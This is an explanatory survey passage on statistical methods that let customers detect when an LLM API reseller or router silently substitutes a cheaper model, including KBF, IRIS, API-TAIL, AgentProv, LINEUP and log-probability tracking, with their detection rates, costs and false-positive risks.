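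The stored answer doesn't have to be correct. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.4 consistently gave 269,325 for the Stirling number $s(11,5)$, a quantity from combinatorics. The correct value is 3,416,930, and 269,325 is the value of $s(10,5)$. A substitute model that gave the correct value would count as a mismatch.

To build a set of probes, the tester asks the genuine model to propose items and values in 15 subjects, including boiling points, chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs. A small, cheap model usually answers the same questions, and the tester discards any item that both models answer the same way. The tester then repeats the remaining questions under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers.

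Next, the tester asks the genuine model the finished set of questions again and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones. Suppose 4 of 100 differ. The true rate could easily be higher than 4%, so KBF uses the upper 99% confidence limit, which is 11.2%. Finally, the tester asks the suspect service the same questions, counts the mismatches, and calculates the probability of getting at least that many at a rate of 11.2%. KBF flags the service if this probability is below 5%, which in this example requires at least 18 mismatches.

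That wide margin protects honest services, and in the published trials it barely reduced detection. The third version reports tests of all pairings of 16 commercial models. KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper than the advertised one or in the same price class, and it flagged none of the 16 models when they were tested against themselves. Another 28 self-tests in September also produced no false flags. With no false flags in 44 tests, the formula used for the upper limit on injected code gives a false-positive rate below about 6.6%, though the tests are not fully independent because most of the original models appear in both sets. An earlier version of the paper recommends several hundred such trials before KBF is used where the stakes are high.

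KBF missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, though no operator would save money that way. All 13 involved small advertised models, which are harder to distinguish from larger ones because they have relatively few stable answers, many of which larger models reproduce.

The third version reports that field tests flagged 7 of 28 services from six resale platforms. An earlier version gives 7 of 27 and breaks them down by model. In that breakdown, six of the seven flagged services were selling Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the six selling GPT-5.4 was flagged. The evidence is much stronger for some flagged services than for others. Answers from one platform's Opus service differed from the stored answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model. Another platform's differed 8.2% of the time, a gap small enough that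 an unusual setting might explain it. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

The audits are cheap enough to repeat often. Once the tester has built the probes, auditing GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, according to the third version.

### When only some requests go to the substitute

An operator can lower the risk of discovery by switching only part of the traffic. Let $P$ now be the distribution of the genuine model's replies to a probe, $R$ the distribution of the substitute's, and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests that the substitute answers. The replies that the tester sees follow the mixture

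$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R.$$

Suppose that the substitute gives some telltale answer with probability $q$, and that the genuine model almost never gives it. One probe then produces a telltale answer with probability $\varepsilon q$, so by the formula for missed triggers the chance that $m$ independent probes produce none is

$$(1-\varepsilon q)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon q m}.$$

To keep the chance of a miss below $\delta$, the tester needs

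$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

probes. If the operator switches 5% of the traffic and the substitute gives the telltale answer half the time, then $\varepsilon q$ is 0.025. For a 5% chance of a miss, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, and $3/0.025$ gives 120 probes. Halving the share of switched traffic doubles the number of probes, so the cost grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

The genuine model must almost never give the telltale answer, which is a strict condition. If it gave that answer 1% of the time, 120 probes of an honest service would produce it at least once about 70% of the time, so a tester who flagged a service for a single telltale answer would accuse most honest operators. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over 120 probes, the genuine model must give the telltale answer at most once in 2,400 replies. By the $3/n$ approximation, showing this would take about 7,200 replies from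 the genuine model with no telltale answer. So 120 probes of the suspect service are enough only after a much larger study of the genuine model, though the tester can reuse that study.

Often no such answer exists, because both models give the same answers at different rates. Suppose that the genuine model picks the number 7 in 30% of its replies and the substitute picks it in 50%. Switching 5% of the traffic raises the rate of sevens from 30% to 31%. The expected surplus of sevens grows in proportion to the number of probes $m$, but the random variation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The surplus stands out only when $m\varepsilon$ is several times larger than $\sqrt{m}$, so the number of probes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a 5% false-positive rate and 95% detection, the two examples require roughly:

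| Share of requests switched | Telltale answer (never against 50%) | Overlapping answers (30% against 50%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 30 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 60 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 120 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 600 | 570,000 |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proves that the number of probes needed can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of traffic switched to another model, and then checks which pattern real models follow. With eight-digit strings, the median pair of commercial models followed the $1/\varepsilon$ pattern, needing about 8 probes when 40% of the traffic was switched, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. These are the numbers of probes at which a mixed service scores higher than an honest one 95% of the time, not the numbers needed for a complete audit with a fixed false-positive rate. The version of IRIS that the researchers recommend for actual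 use needs more probes, following the $1/\varepsilon^2$ pattern, because it guards more carefully against false flags.

In a trial of that version, the researchers took real replies from 17 models and, for each pair tested, replaced 30% of one model's replies with the other's. With 80 probes, IRIS detected 85% of these mixtures and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. The 85% average covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the models' answers were too similar, and many of those pairs were close relatives. If IRIS missed all 54, its average detection rate across all 272 pairs would fall to 68%. An operator would be likely to substitute a cheaper relative of the advertised model, so a customer can't count on the 85% rate.

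The rate of telltale answers also gives an estimate of how much traffic the operator switched. If $f$ is the observed rate and $\alpha$ the genuine model's rate, then

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}.$$

With $f$ at 16%, $\alpha$ at 1% and $q$ at 51%, the estimate is 30%. If the tester doesn't know the substitute, and therefore doesn't know $q$, setting $q$ to 1 gives a minimum, here about 15%. For known substitutes, the estimates in the trial were off by about 4 percentage points. IRIS can also detect a substitute missing from its training data, though leaving the substitute out lowered the detection rate from 85% to 78%.

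This arithmetic assumes that the operator routes each probe separately. KBF puts up to ten questions in one request, and a router sends the whole request to one model, so a set of 300 questions may take only 30 requests. If the operator sends 5% of requests to the substitute, the chance that all 30 go to the genuine model is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, and in that case no analysis of the answers can reveal the substitution. Earlier versions of the KBF paper treated the questions as independent. The third version models whole requests and asks every question twice. In its simulations, the share of requests that had to go to the substitute for KBF to reach a 95% detection rate ranged from 15% to 55%.

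### Honest settings that lead to false accusations

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also tests IRIS on a single open-weight model that several OpenRouter providers offered. IRIS found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of providers. The paper attributes the differences to rounding of the weights and to the GPU routines, and counts them as successes. Heavy rounding can be a hidden downgrade, but a customer would learn very little about whether a provider had switched to another model from a test that flags almost every pair.

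Added instructions cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues took five open-weight models, left the weights and sampling settings unchanged, and added a system prompt of one of three kinds: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They then compared each model with itself, without the prompt. Every flag in this experiment is false by construction. The number of models that each test wrongly flagged was:

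| Added system prompt | MET | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In 15 trials, MET produced 10 false positives, RUT produced 8, and AgentProv, the test that Wang and colleagues propose, produced 1. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for AgentProv's false positive rate is wide, from 0.2% to 32%, but the difference from MET is large. Added text is also common in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts of 75 OpenRouter services with the models' official prompt templates and found that 44% of the services deviated.

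In a similar comparison in the third version of the KBF paper, Fang and colleagues tested five unchanged models under six serving configurations. Over 30 trials, KBF never wrongly flagged a model, while IRIS did so 6 times and MET 29 times. Even under ordinary settings, IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 models (25%), compared with the 1.7% its own developers measured. But Fang and colleagues spread 64 replies over six kinds of probe, while the IRIS developers used 80 replies to one kind. Fang and colleagues also have a competing method to promote, so a trial by a third group would be more convincing than either figure.

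KBF tolerates changed settings because a system prompt that alters the wording of a reply seldom alters a number the model has firmly memorised. API-TAIL and AgentProv handle changed settings in other ways.

### API-TAIL: allowing for many honest configurations

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *API-TAIL* that a setting such as temperature affects all the replies, while using a different model for some requests adds a few odd ones. Their test therefore corrects for the shift shared by the whole batch, then looks for odd replies. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, but the suspect service only has to return text.

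The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each reply through the genuine model to see how probable it finds every token. The surprisal of token $t$, written $s_t$, is the negative logarithm of that probability. From its own probabilities, the model also gives the average surprisal to expect at that point, $H_t$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The score of a reply is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

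For a genuine reply, the score $z$ should usually be close to zero, and a value above 3 should be rare. The tester doesn't know the provider's temperature, so they calculate the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and pick the temperature that makes the sum of the scores nearly zero. The test result is the number of replies that still score above 3.

To decide how many such replies should trigger a flag, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, rounding, system prompts and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they found the threshold that would keep false flags to at most 5%, then used the highest of these thresholds. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the test flags a service when more than 5 of the 200 replies score above 3. If the operator switches 10% of the requests, about 20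 replies come from the substitute, and the test flags the service even if only 6 of them score above 3.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it as advertised. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on every service. They then simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a different model, using real replies from six cheaper or older models. The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and reply length. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on one GPU.

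The three weaker results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. In one of them, where the replies were long and came from the developer's own platform, the test detected none of the services that switched 10% of requests and only 7% of those that switched 25%. When the replies came from another company's copy of the same older model, the test detected 69% of the services that switched 10% of requests. Detection therefore depends on both which model the operator substitutes and how the operator runs it.

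Tests that tolerate more honest settings usually detect less tampering. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated MET and RUT to accept the same range of configurations, neither test detected any of the services that switched 10% of requests in the main trials with short replies. The new thresholds were higher than any score that so small a change could produce. API-TAIL could keep a low threshold because it corrects for temperature first.

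The tester still has to guess in advance what honest providers do. The developer of Qwen applies a penalty that discourages the model from reusing words. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of their list of legitimate configurations, the test flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of simulated audits. Another provider documents that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A tester should therefore read a provider's documentation before accusing it based on such a test.

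### AgentProv: comparing which tools a model picks

AgentProv checks a model's identity by its choice of tools rather than the wording of its replies. Each of its 20 probes gives the model an everyday task, such as sending an email, and several tools that could all do it, such as one each for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and Wang and colleagues reasoned that an added system prompt would seldom change them. The method also suits services that return only a tool call.

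The tester asks each question 50 times, listing the tools in random order so that their position doesn't skew the results, and records how often the model picks each tool. The tester does the same with the reference, then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies to get a distance. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, software pools the choices for each question, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the distance. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the service.

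In tests on 36 open-weight models, AgentProv distinguished the two models in all 630 possible pairs and raised no flags when it compared each model with itself. It also accepted nine OpenAI models that OpenRouter resold, using OpenAI's official service as the reference. The full 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

Of nine other services at OpenRouter, MET flagged eight, RUT seven and AgentProv two. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the official template would produce, a sign of a hidden system prompt. MET flagged all five, while AgentProv flagged only the one with the largest surplus, 25 tokens. This is consistent with MET reacting to added prompts. But nobody outside these companies knows which models the nine services ran, so AgentProv may have missed some substitutions.

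AgentProv is much weaker when the operator sends only part of the traffic to a substitute model. With GPT-4o-mini standing in for GPT-4o, it flagged the service when 60% of requests went to the substitute but not when 50% did. With GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4, the threshold was 70%. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits what an operator can gain. An operator who switches half the requests still gets half the savings of a full switch without being flagged.

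This is a particular problem for closed models, where a tester has no weights and so cannot use API-TAIL. At the published sample sizes, a router that sends 5% of such requests to a cheaper model would probably pass both KBF and AgentProv. IRIS might catch it if the two models' random choices differ clearly, but on the evidence from Fang and colleagues, it would also wrongly flag honest routers more often. A larger sample would help, as long as the provider does not recognise the probes and answer them with the genuine model.

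## A model switched in mid-conversation: passive and active detection compared

Most tests for model substitution send each probe as a new conversation, so an operator could pass them by behaving honestly at the start of every conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) tests both passive observation and active probes on a router that answers the first four turns with the advertised model and every later turn with a cheaper one. The passive method missed many of the substitutes. The probes caught all of them but also flagged honest models.

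### Why an operator would wait until the fifth turn

A chat program normally resends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service keeps no memory between requests unless the user opts into a test feature, and that the earlier replies in a conversation don't have to come from Claude. A router can therefore send four turns to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and then send the transcript to Claude Haiku 5.5, which continues as if it had written the earlier replies.

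Later turns cost more because the conversation history keeps growing. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, turns 5 to 8 contained 79% of all input tokens. Switching models after turn 4 cut the operator's bill by 52% to 61%. Haiku's list price is a twentieth of Sonnet's for both input and output.

These savings depend on the operator paying full price for the history every time. But providers offer caching, which makes it cheaper to process the same text again. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens for cached history on Sonnet 5.5, instead of $2. Uncached input on Haiku also costs $0.10 per million tokens. Each model has its own cache, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, so Haiku has to process the whole history from scratch on the first turn after the switch.

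Caching reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose every user message has 50 tokens and every reply has 500. At these prices, switching after turn 4 saves about 59% of the bill without caching and 49% with it, mostly because Haiku's replies are much cheaper. The saving on history is smaller in very long sessions because Haiku's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which raises the cost of its cached history from a tenth of Sonnet's to half.

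### What the passive classifier missed

Tian took 200 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and later added 60 more. A small model wrote the remaining user messages in advance, so they did not depend on the replies. Each model answered the scripts from start to finish. The advertised model was either Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. To create a handoff, Tian kept its first four replies and had a substitute answer the rest.

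The passive method was a text classifier that Tian had trained to tell 11 models apart by their ordinary replies. For each reply, it gives a score for how likely the advertised model is to have written it. Tian flagged a substitute's fifth reply if it scored below about 95% of the advertised model's own fifth replies. In practice this wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of genuine replies. The share of substitute replies that the classifier flagged was:

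| Advertised model → substitute | Substitute wrote the whole conversation | After a handoff | After a handoff, retrained classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet → Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet → DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Sonnet → MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| Sol → Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Sol → DeepSeek | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sol → MiniMax | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The handoff made substitutes for Sonnet much harder to detect, but made little difference for two of the three substitutes for Sol. Detection fell more with a simpler classifier based on short sequences of words and characters. Its detection rate for DeepSeek in place of Sol dropped from 83% to 43%.

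For the last column, Tian added examples of handoffs to the training data. When the substitute replaced Sonnet, this raised detection by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek and 8 for Haiku, but not at all for MiniMax. MiniMax was not among the 11 models, so the classifier had no examples of its handoffs. Detection of MiniMax still rose by 12 points when it replaced Sol, but a tester can't rely on retraining to catch a substitute that is missing from the training data.

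### Why the substitute sounds like the advertised model

A language model predicts what comes next from everything in the conversation, including the style of earlier replies. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models almost always adapted to the style of a dialogue more than a random control, and often more than people do.

In Tian's experiment, continuing another model's conversation raised the classifier's score for that model by 6.5 on average. The score is a log-odds, so this multiplies the odds by nearly 700. To find the cause, Tian kept the fifth user message the same and changed only the earlier replies:

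- When a third model restated the replies in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the rewriting.
- When a third model rewrote the replies in its own style, the substitute's reply moved towards that third model by about 2.0, or 1.1 after Tian excluded paraphrases that had probably lost content.
- When Tian removed the headings, lists and other markdown formatting, the shift shrank by 63% for cheaper models from the same company, but by only 23% for open-weight models.

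Direct copying does not explain the effect. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies appeared in the earlier conversation, and masking them did not change the shift. The imitation was still strong six turns after the handoff, so waiting a few turns wouldn't restore the classifier's accuracy.

The scripted user messages may exaggerate the effect. Across four pairs of open-weight models, the shift ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 with messages from real users and from 1.0 to 8.4 with scripted messages. For two of the pairs, the shift was smaller by roughly half or more with real messages.

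### Probes detect the switch but flag honest models

For the active test, Tian copied the conversation at turn 5 and added a probe as the next user message. The probes asked for random choices, much like those in the IRIS audit, and Tian repeated each one three times. Tian set the threshold using the advertised model's answers in fresh conversations.

These probes detected every substitute in every session, both immediately after the handoff and three turns later. An answer that is just a coin flip or a digit leaves almost no room for style, so imitating the earlier replies doesn't hide the substitute. Asking the model for its name was useless by comparison, because DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

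However, a long conversation also changes the genuine model's random choices. Tian tested nine models against their own answers from fresh conversations, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest sessions. The probes flagged Gemma-3-27B in 100% of long conversations, MiniMax in 53%, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. The other four models stayed at or below 15%. Gemma's "random" digit changed from 3 in 94% of replies in fresh conversations to 7 in 77% of replies in long ones.

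The test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares two sets of replies character by character, did worse. With a fresh reference, it flagged each of the nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions. The rate was 1% to 11% when Tian compared fresh replies with other fresh replies.

When few routers switch models, false flags at these rates can outnumber correct ones, even if a test catches every switch. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 routers switch from Sonnet to Haiku after turn 4, and a tester checks one long conversation on each. The probes would flag all 20, along with about 274 of the 980 honest routers, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. The passive classifier would catch about 11 of the 20 and flag 59 to 98 honest routers, so 10% to 16% of its flags would be correct, which is also too low to justify an accusation.

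Both methods make errors because they don't account for the conversation history. The passive classifier learned each model's style from conversations that the model wrote alone, and the probes' reference came from conversations with no history. When Tian set the probes' threshold using the genuine model's answers after similar conversations, the probes still detected 89% to 100% of the substitutes and no longer flagged the drift as tampering. Setting the threshold this way requires access to the official service.

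### How easily a router can recognise a probe

Even with the right reference, a probe fails if the operator can recognise it and answer it with the genuine model. Tian tested how hard probes are to recognise, using 407 of them in four kinds: questions about identity, requests for random choices, tests of knowledge, and questions about opinions and values. A simple classifier that counts words and characters learned to separate them from 6,600 ordinary user messages.

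When trained on examples of all four kinds of probe, the classifier recognised 98% of the probes and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages. An operator could therefore use the genuine model for nearly every probe and only 1% of other requests. Hiding a probe inside a natural request reduced recognition to 46%.

New kinds of probe were harder to recognise. The classifier caught only 4% of random-choice probes when its training data contained no examples of them. But a single example was enough for it to recognise that kind, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* provides examples by printing its probes in full.

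In that paper's own recognition test, a similar classifier caught all 13 plain requests for random output and three of four reworded ones. A different disguise asked for the random digits inside a line of a made-up device log. It got past a filter for digits-only replies, and eight replies were still enough to identify all five commercial models in the trial. But the tester needs a new reference for each disguise. When the reference came from the plain probe, eight disguised replies identified the right model only 40% to 74% of the time.

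Repetition could also reveal a test. The audit in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* sends 250 requests but uses only five questions, which ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours.

### Knowledge questions are a partial exception

KBF, which uses questions about obscure numerical facts that one model recalls consistently, did better on both problems. Tian's classifier recognised none of KBF's fill-in-the-blank questions without an example, and 40% after being given one. Fang and colleagues have since rewritten the prompts as ordinary questions and sent them one at a time. KBF still detected all ten substitutions they tried and raised no false flags in five honest trials.

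Long conversations also affect factual answers less than they affect random ones. In Tian's smaller version of KBF, a threshold set using fresh conversations wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in 25% of long sessions and the genuine Qwen3-32B in 11%. KBF's own rule, which allows for the highest plausible error rate of the genuine model, reduced these figures to 0% and 5% and still caught 97% of the substitutes after a handoff.

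The exception is only partial because KBF needs enough stable facts about each model. Tian found 118 for Gemma and Qwen3 but only 6 for OLMo-3.1-32B, too few for a test. The advertised models in this trial were also all open-weight, so the 97% may not apply to Sonnet or Sol.

### LINEUP: comparing replies to the same conversation

Tian's own test, LINEUP, requires no special questions. It asks whether the router's reply stands out among replies that the official service gives to the same conversation. The tester:

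1. holds an ordinary conversation through the router and saves the reply at the turn to be checked;
2. immediately sends the same history and user message to the official service $m$ times, with the same settings;
3. scores all $m+1$ replies by how much they resemble the advertised model's writing;
4. records where the router's reply ranks, and repeats the procedure on later turns.

The history in step 2 includes every reply the router has given, even if a substitute model wrote some of them, so the official model continues from the same text as the router's model.

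Let $L$ be the number of official replies that score lower than the router's reply, $E$ the number that score the same, and $V$ a random number between 0 and 1. The result for one turn is

$$u = \frac{L + V(E+1)}{m+1}.$$

Suppose that four official replies score 2.1, 2.8, 3.4 and 4.0, and the router's reply scores 1.5. No official reply scores the same or lower, so $u = V/5$. If $V$ is 0.3, $u$ is 0.06. If the router's reply had scored 2.5 instead, one official reply would have scored lower and $u$ would have been $(1+0.3)/5 = 0.26$.

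If the router is honest, its reply is a fifth draw from the same model in the same situation. It is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth, and the random number $V$ spreads $u$ evenly between 0 and 1. This holds however the tester scores the replies. A poor scoring method makes substitutes harder to detect, but it doesn't produce more false flags.

The tester then combines $k$ turns with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling evidence from separate tests:

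$$F = -2\sum_{t=1}^{k} \ln u_t.$$

For an honest router, $F$ averages 2 per turn, and over four turns it exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If the four values of $u$ are 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.07, $F$ is 18.0, so the tester flags the router. No single turn would have led to a flag, because each value is above 0.05.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had already used ranks in its test, RUT, but only for single questions. RUT needs a local copy of the genuine model, whereas LINEUP needs only text from the official service and so also works for closed models.

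### Why one turn is not enough

With few official replies, even the most obvious substitute usually passes on a single turn. If the router's reply always ranks last of five, $u$ is $V/5$, which falls below 0.05 only when $V$ is below 0.25. In general, at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the detection rate for one turn cannot exceed

$$(m+1)\alpha.$$

With $m=4$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 25%. To flag every substitute from one turn, a tester would need at least 19 official replies, and the substitute would have to rank last every time.

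Four turns with four official replies each require 16 calls and raise the limit to about 96%. Making fewer calls per turn is not worth the loss in detection. After four turns, LINEUP detected 82% of substitute sessions with four official replies per turn, 51% with two and 29% with one.

### How well LINEUP works

For the main trial, Tian fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran 80 honest sessions each for Sonnet and Sol, plus 40 sessions for each of six substitutions. After four turns, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of the honest sessions (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.4%) and 81% of the substitute sessions.

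Tian also gave the passive classifier a better reference on the same conversations: other honest sessions from the same period with the same settings. The flag rates after four turns were:

| Session | LINEUP | Passive classifier with better reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest Sonnet | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet → Haiku | 78% | 70% |
| Sonnet → DeepSeek | 62% | 62% |
| Sonnet → MiniMax | 93% | 95% |
| Honest Sol | 5% | 11% |
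| Sol → Luna | 97% | 93% |
| Sol → DeepSeek | 97% | 97% |
| Sol → MiniMax | 57% | 42% |

The two methods performed similarly. Tian had predicted that LINEUP would do better on Haiku, but the difference of 8 percentage points could easily be chance with so few sessions. On a single turn, the passive classifier was clearly better, detecting 55% of substitutes to LINEUP's 25%. Much of the passive method's earlier failure therefore came from its reference and from judging a single reply.

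Unlike the passive threshold, LINEUP doesn't need a stock of recent honest conversations, which customers seldom have. It also outperforms the threshold when the score is crude. With the classifier based on word and character sequences, LINEUP detected 75% of substitutes over four turns, compared with 55% for the threshold.

A variant called LINEUP-MMD compares the numerical summaries that the classifier's neural network produces from the replies, instead of ranking a single score. It detected every substitute session after four turns and flagged 5% of honest ones. Tian added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

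The 16 official calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. That is cheap for an occasional check, but a customer who audited every turn would pay the official service for four replies per turn and lose any saving from using the router.

The official replies should come from the same period as the router's. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, which Tian attributes to the delay. The evidence for this is weak, because a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would flag at least three of 24 honest sessions about 12% of the time, and that run also used a different reasoning setting. Collecting both sets of replies within the same minute, as Tian advises, would remove any effect of delay.

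The choice of score determines which honest changes LINEUP flags. In trials with open-weight models, the classifier's score flagged 0% to 14% of sessions in which only the temperature, system prompt or rounding of the weights had changed. A score based on the probability the advertised model assigned to each token flagged every session in which the temperature had changed. The classifier's score is the better choice for a tester who only wants to know which model answered.

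### Is LINEUP active or passive?

LINEUP combines passive and active detection. The test is passive toward the router, which receives no request designed to expose tampering, and the conversation can be one that a customer was having anyway. But the tester also has to send new requests to the official service, because without the replies there would be nothing to rank.

This arrangement prevents the operator from recognising the test. The probe classifier flagged none of the 320 user messages in Tian's audited conversations, and the calls to the official service never pass through the router. To be sure of passing, an operator would have to serve the genuine model on ordinary conversations, which is what the customer is paying for.

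The need for references from the official service also limits who can use the test. Someone who chose a router because the official service is unavailable in their region cannot collect them. The test is also of little use on old logs, because the official model may have changed since the conversation. A customer who audits a private conversation also sends its contents to a second company.

### Where LINEUP is weaker

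The operator can still try to beat the score. In trials with open-weight models, Tian simulated a router that knew the classifier, generated eight replies from the substitute each time, and returned the one that looked most like the advertised model. Detection fell from 90% to 78%. Eight replies from Haiku cost $4 per million tokens of output the customer sees, compared with $10 for Sonnet, so the attack could still be profitable. Keeping the score secret would make the attack harder, as would adding a second score. LINEUP-MMD still detected the substitution in every session. Tian did not test the attack on closed models, or test an attacker who targets LINEUP-MMD directly.

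LINEUP also detects fewer sessions when the operator switches only some of the later turns. With eight official replies per turn, again on open-weight models, it detected 78% to 79% of sessions over eight turns when half the replies came from the substitute, and about 35% when a quarter did.

The main evidence comes from chats with only two closed models. Tian ran a small trial on open-weight models with a long system prompt and tool list like a coding agent's. Detection was between 81% and 93%, but only 1% of the replies called a tool, and no software executed the calls. Wang and colleagues point out that much serving software discards a model's text when the model calls a tool, which would leave LINEUP's text classifier with nothing to score.

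Tests built for agents use actions instead. AgentProv compares which tools a model picks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) introduces LIDAR, which identifies the model behind a coding agent from three pairs of coding tasks that show how the agent checks its work, how it recovers from failures, and what it does when a specification contradicts the tests. According to Tian, neither method uses references that share the conversation's history. LINEUP's ranking would work with a score for tool calls, but Tian tested only text.

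Coding agents also switch models for legitimate reasons. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a safety filter flags certain requests to its Fable models or Opus 5, Claude Code runs them on another model and continues the session there. A tester who compared the later turns with the original model would detect a real substitution, but one the provider had disclosed, so the audit should leave those turns out.

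## Detecting silent changes to a served model

Many customers cannot compare a service with the genuine model because they have neither the model's weights nor access to the official service. They can still check whether the service has changed by sending the same requests every hour or every day and comparing the new replies with older ones from the same endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a particular model). Ordinary traffic is less useful for this because customers ask different questions from week to week, which also changes the replies.

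Monitoring for silent changes has to be cheap because it never ends. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

### Log-probability tracking

In log-probability tracking (LT), the tester sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Providers that offer log probabilities return them for between 5 and 20 tokens. A slightly altered model may well pick the same token as before, but the probabilities shift because fine-tuning or rounding usually affects all the weights.

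The log probabilities also vary between identical requests, for the same reasons that honest replies differ at temperature zero. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's values for "x" fluctuated around steady averages. LT therefore compares averages. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the old replies, $\bar b_i$ its average in an equal number of new replies, and $n$ the number of different tokens that appear in either set. The statistic is

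$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.4, −1.5 and −2.6 last week and −0.5, −1.2 and −2.6 this week. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so their mean, $S$, is about 0.13. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.

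Whether 0.13 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates. LT tests this with a permutation test, the same random reshuffling that AgentProv uses for tool choices. If fewer than 5% of the reshuffles give a value of $S$ at least as large as the observed value, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

### How small a change LT can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 slight variants of a model. Some variants get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, with a single conversation per step. Others get the same training through LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. The rest have either at least about 0.1% of their weights deleted or random noise added to every weight. The team applied the benchmark to five open-weight models, producing 290 variants.

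The researchers compared LT with Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares replies character by character, and MMLU-ALG, which tracks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a comparison involving an altered model gives a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

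| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| LT | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

LT is clearly cheaper than MMLU-ALG, but its advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt per hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten replies per prompt from each side, so collecting a new set at that rate would take ten hours.

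LT's advantage is clearer for very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while MMLU-ALG needed one in 16 to be deleted and MET needed half. LT also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The AUC differed by only about 0.01 between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens, so a longer prompt hardly helped.

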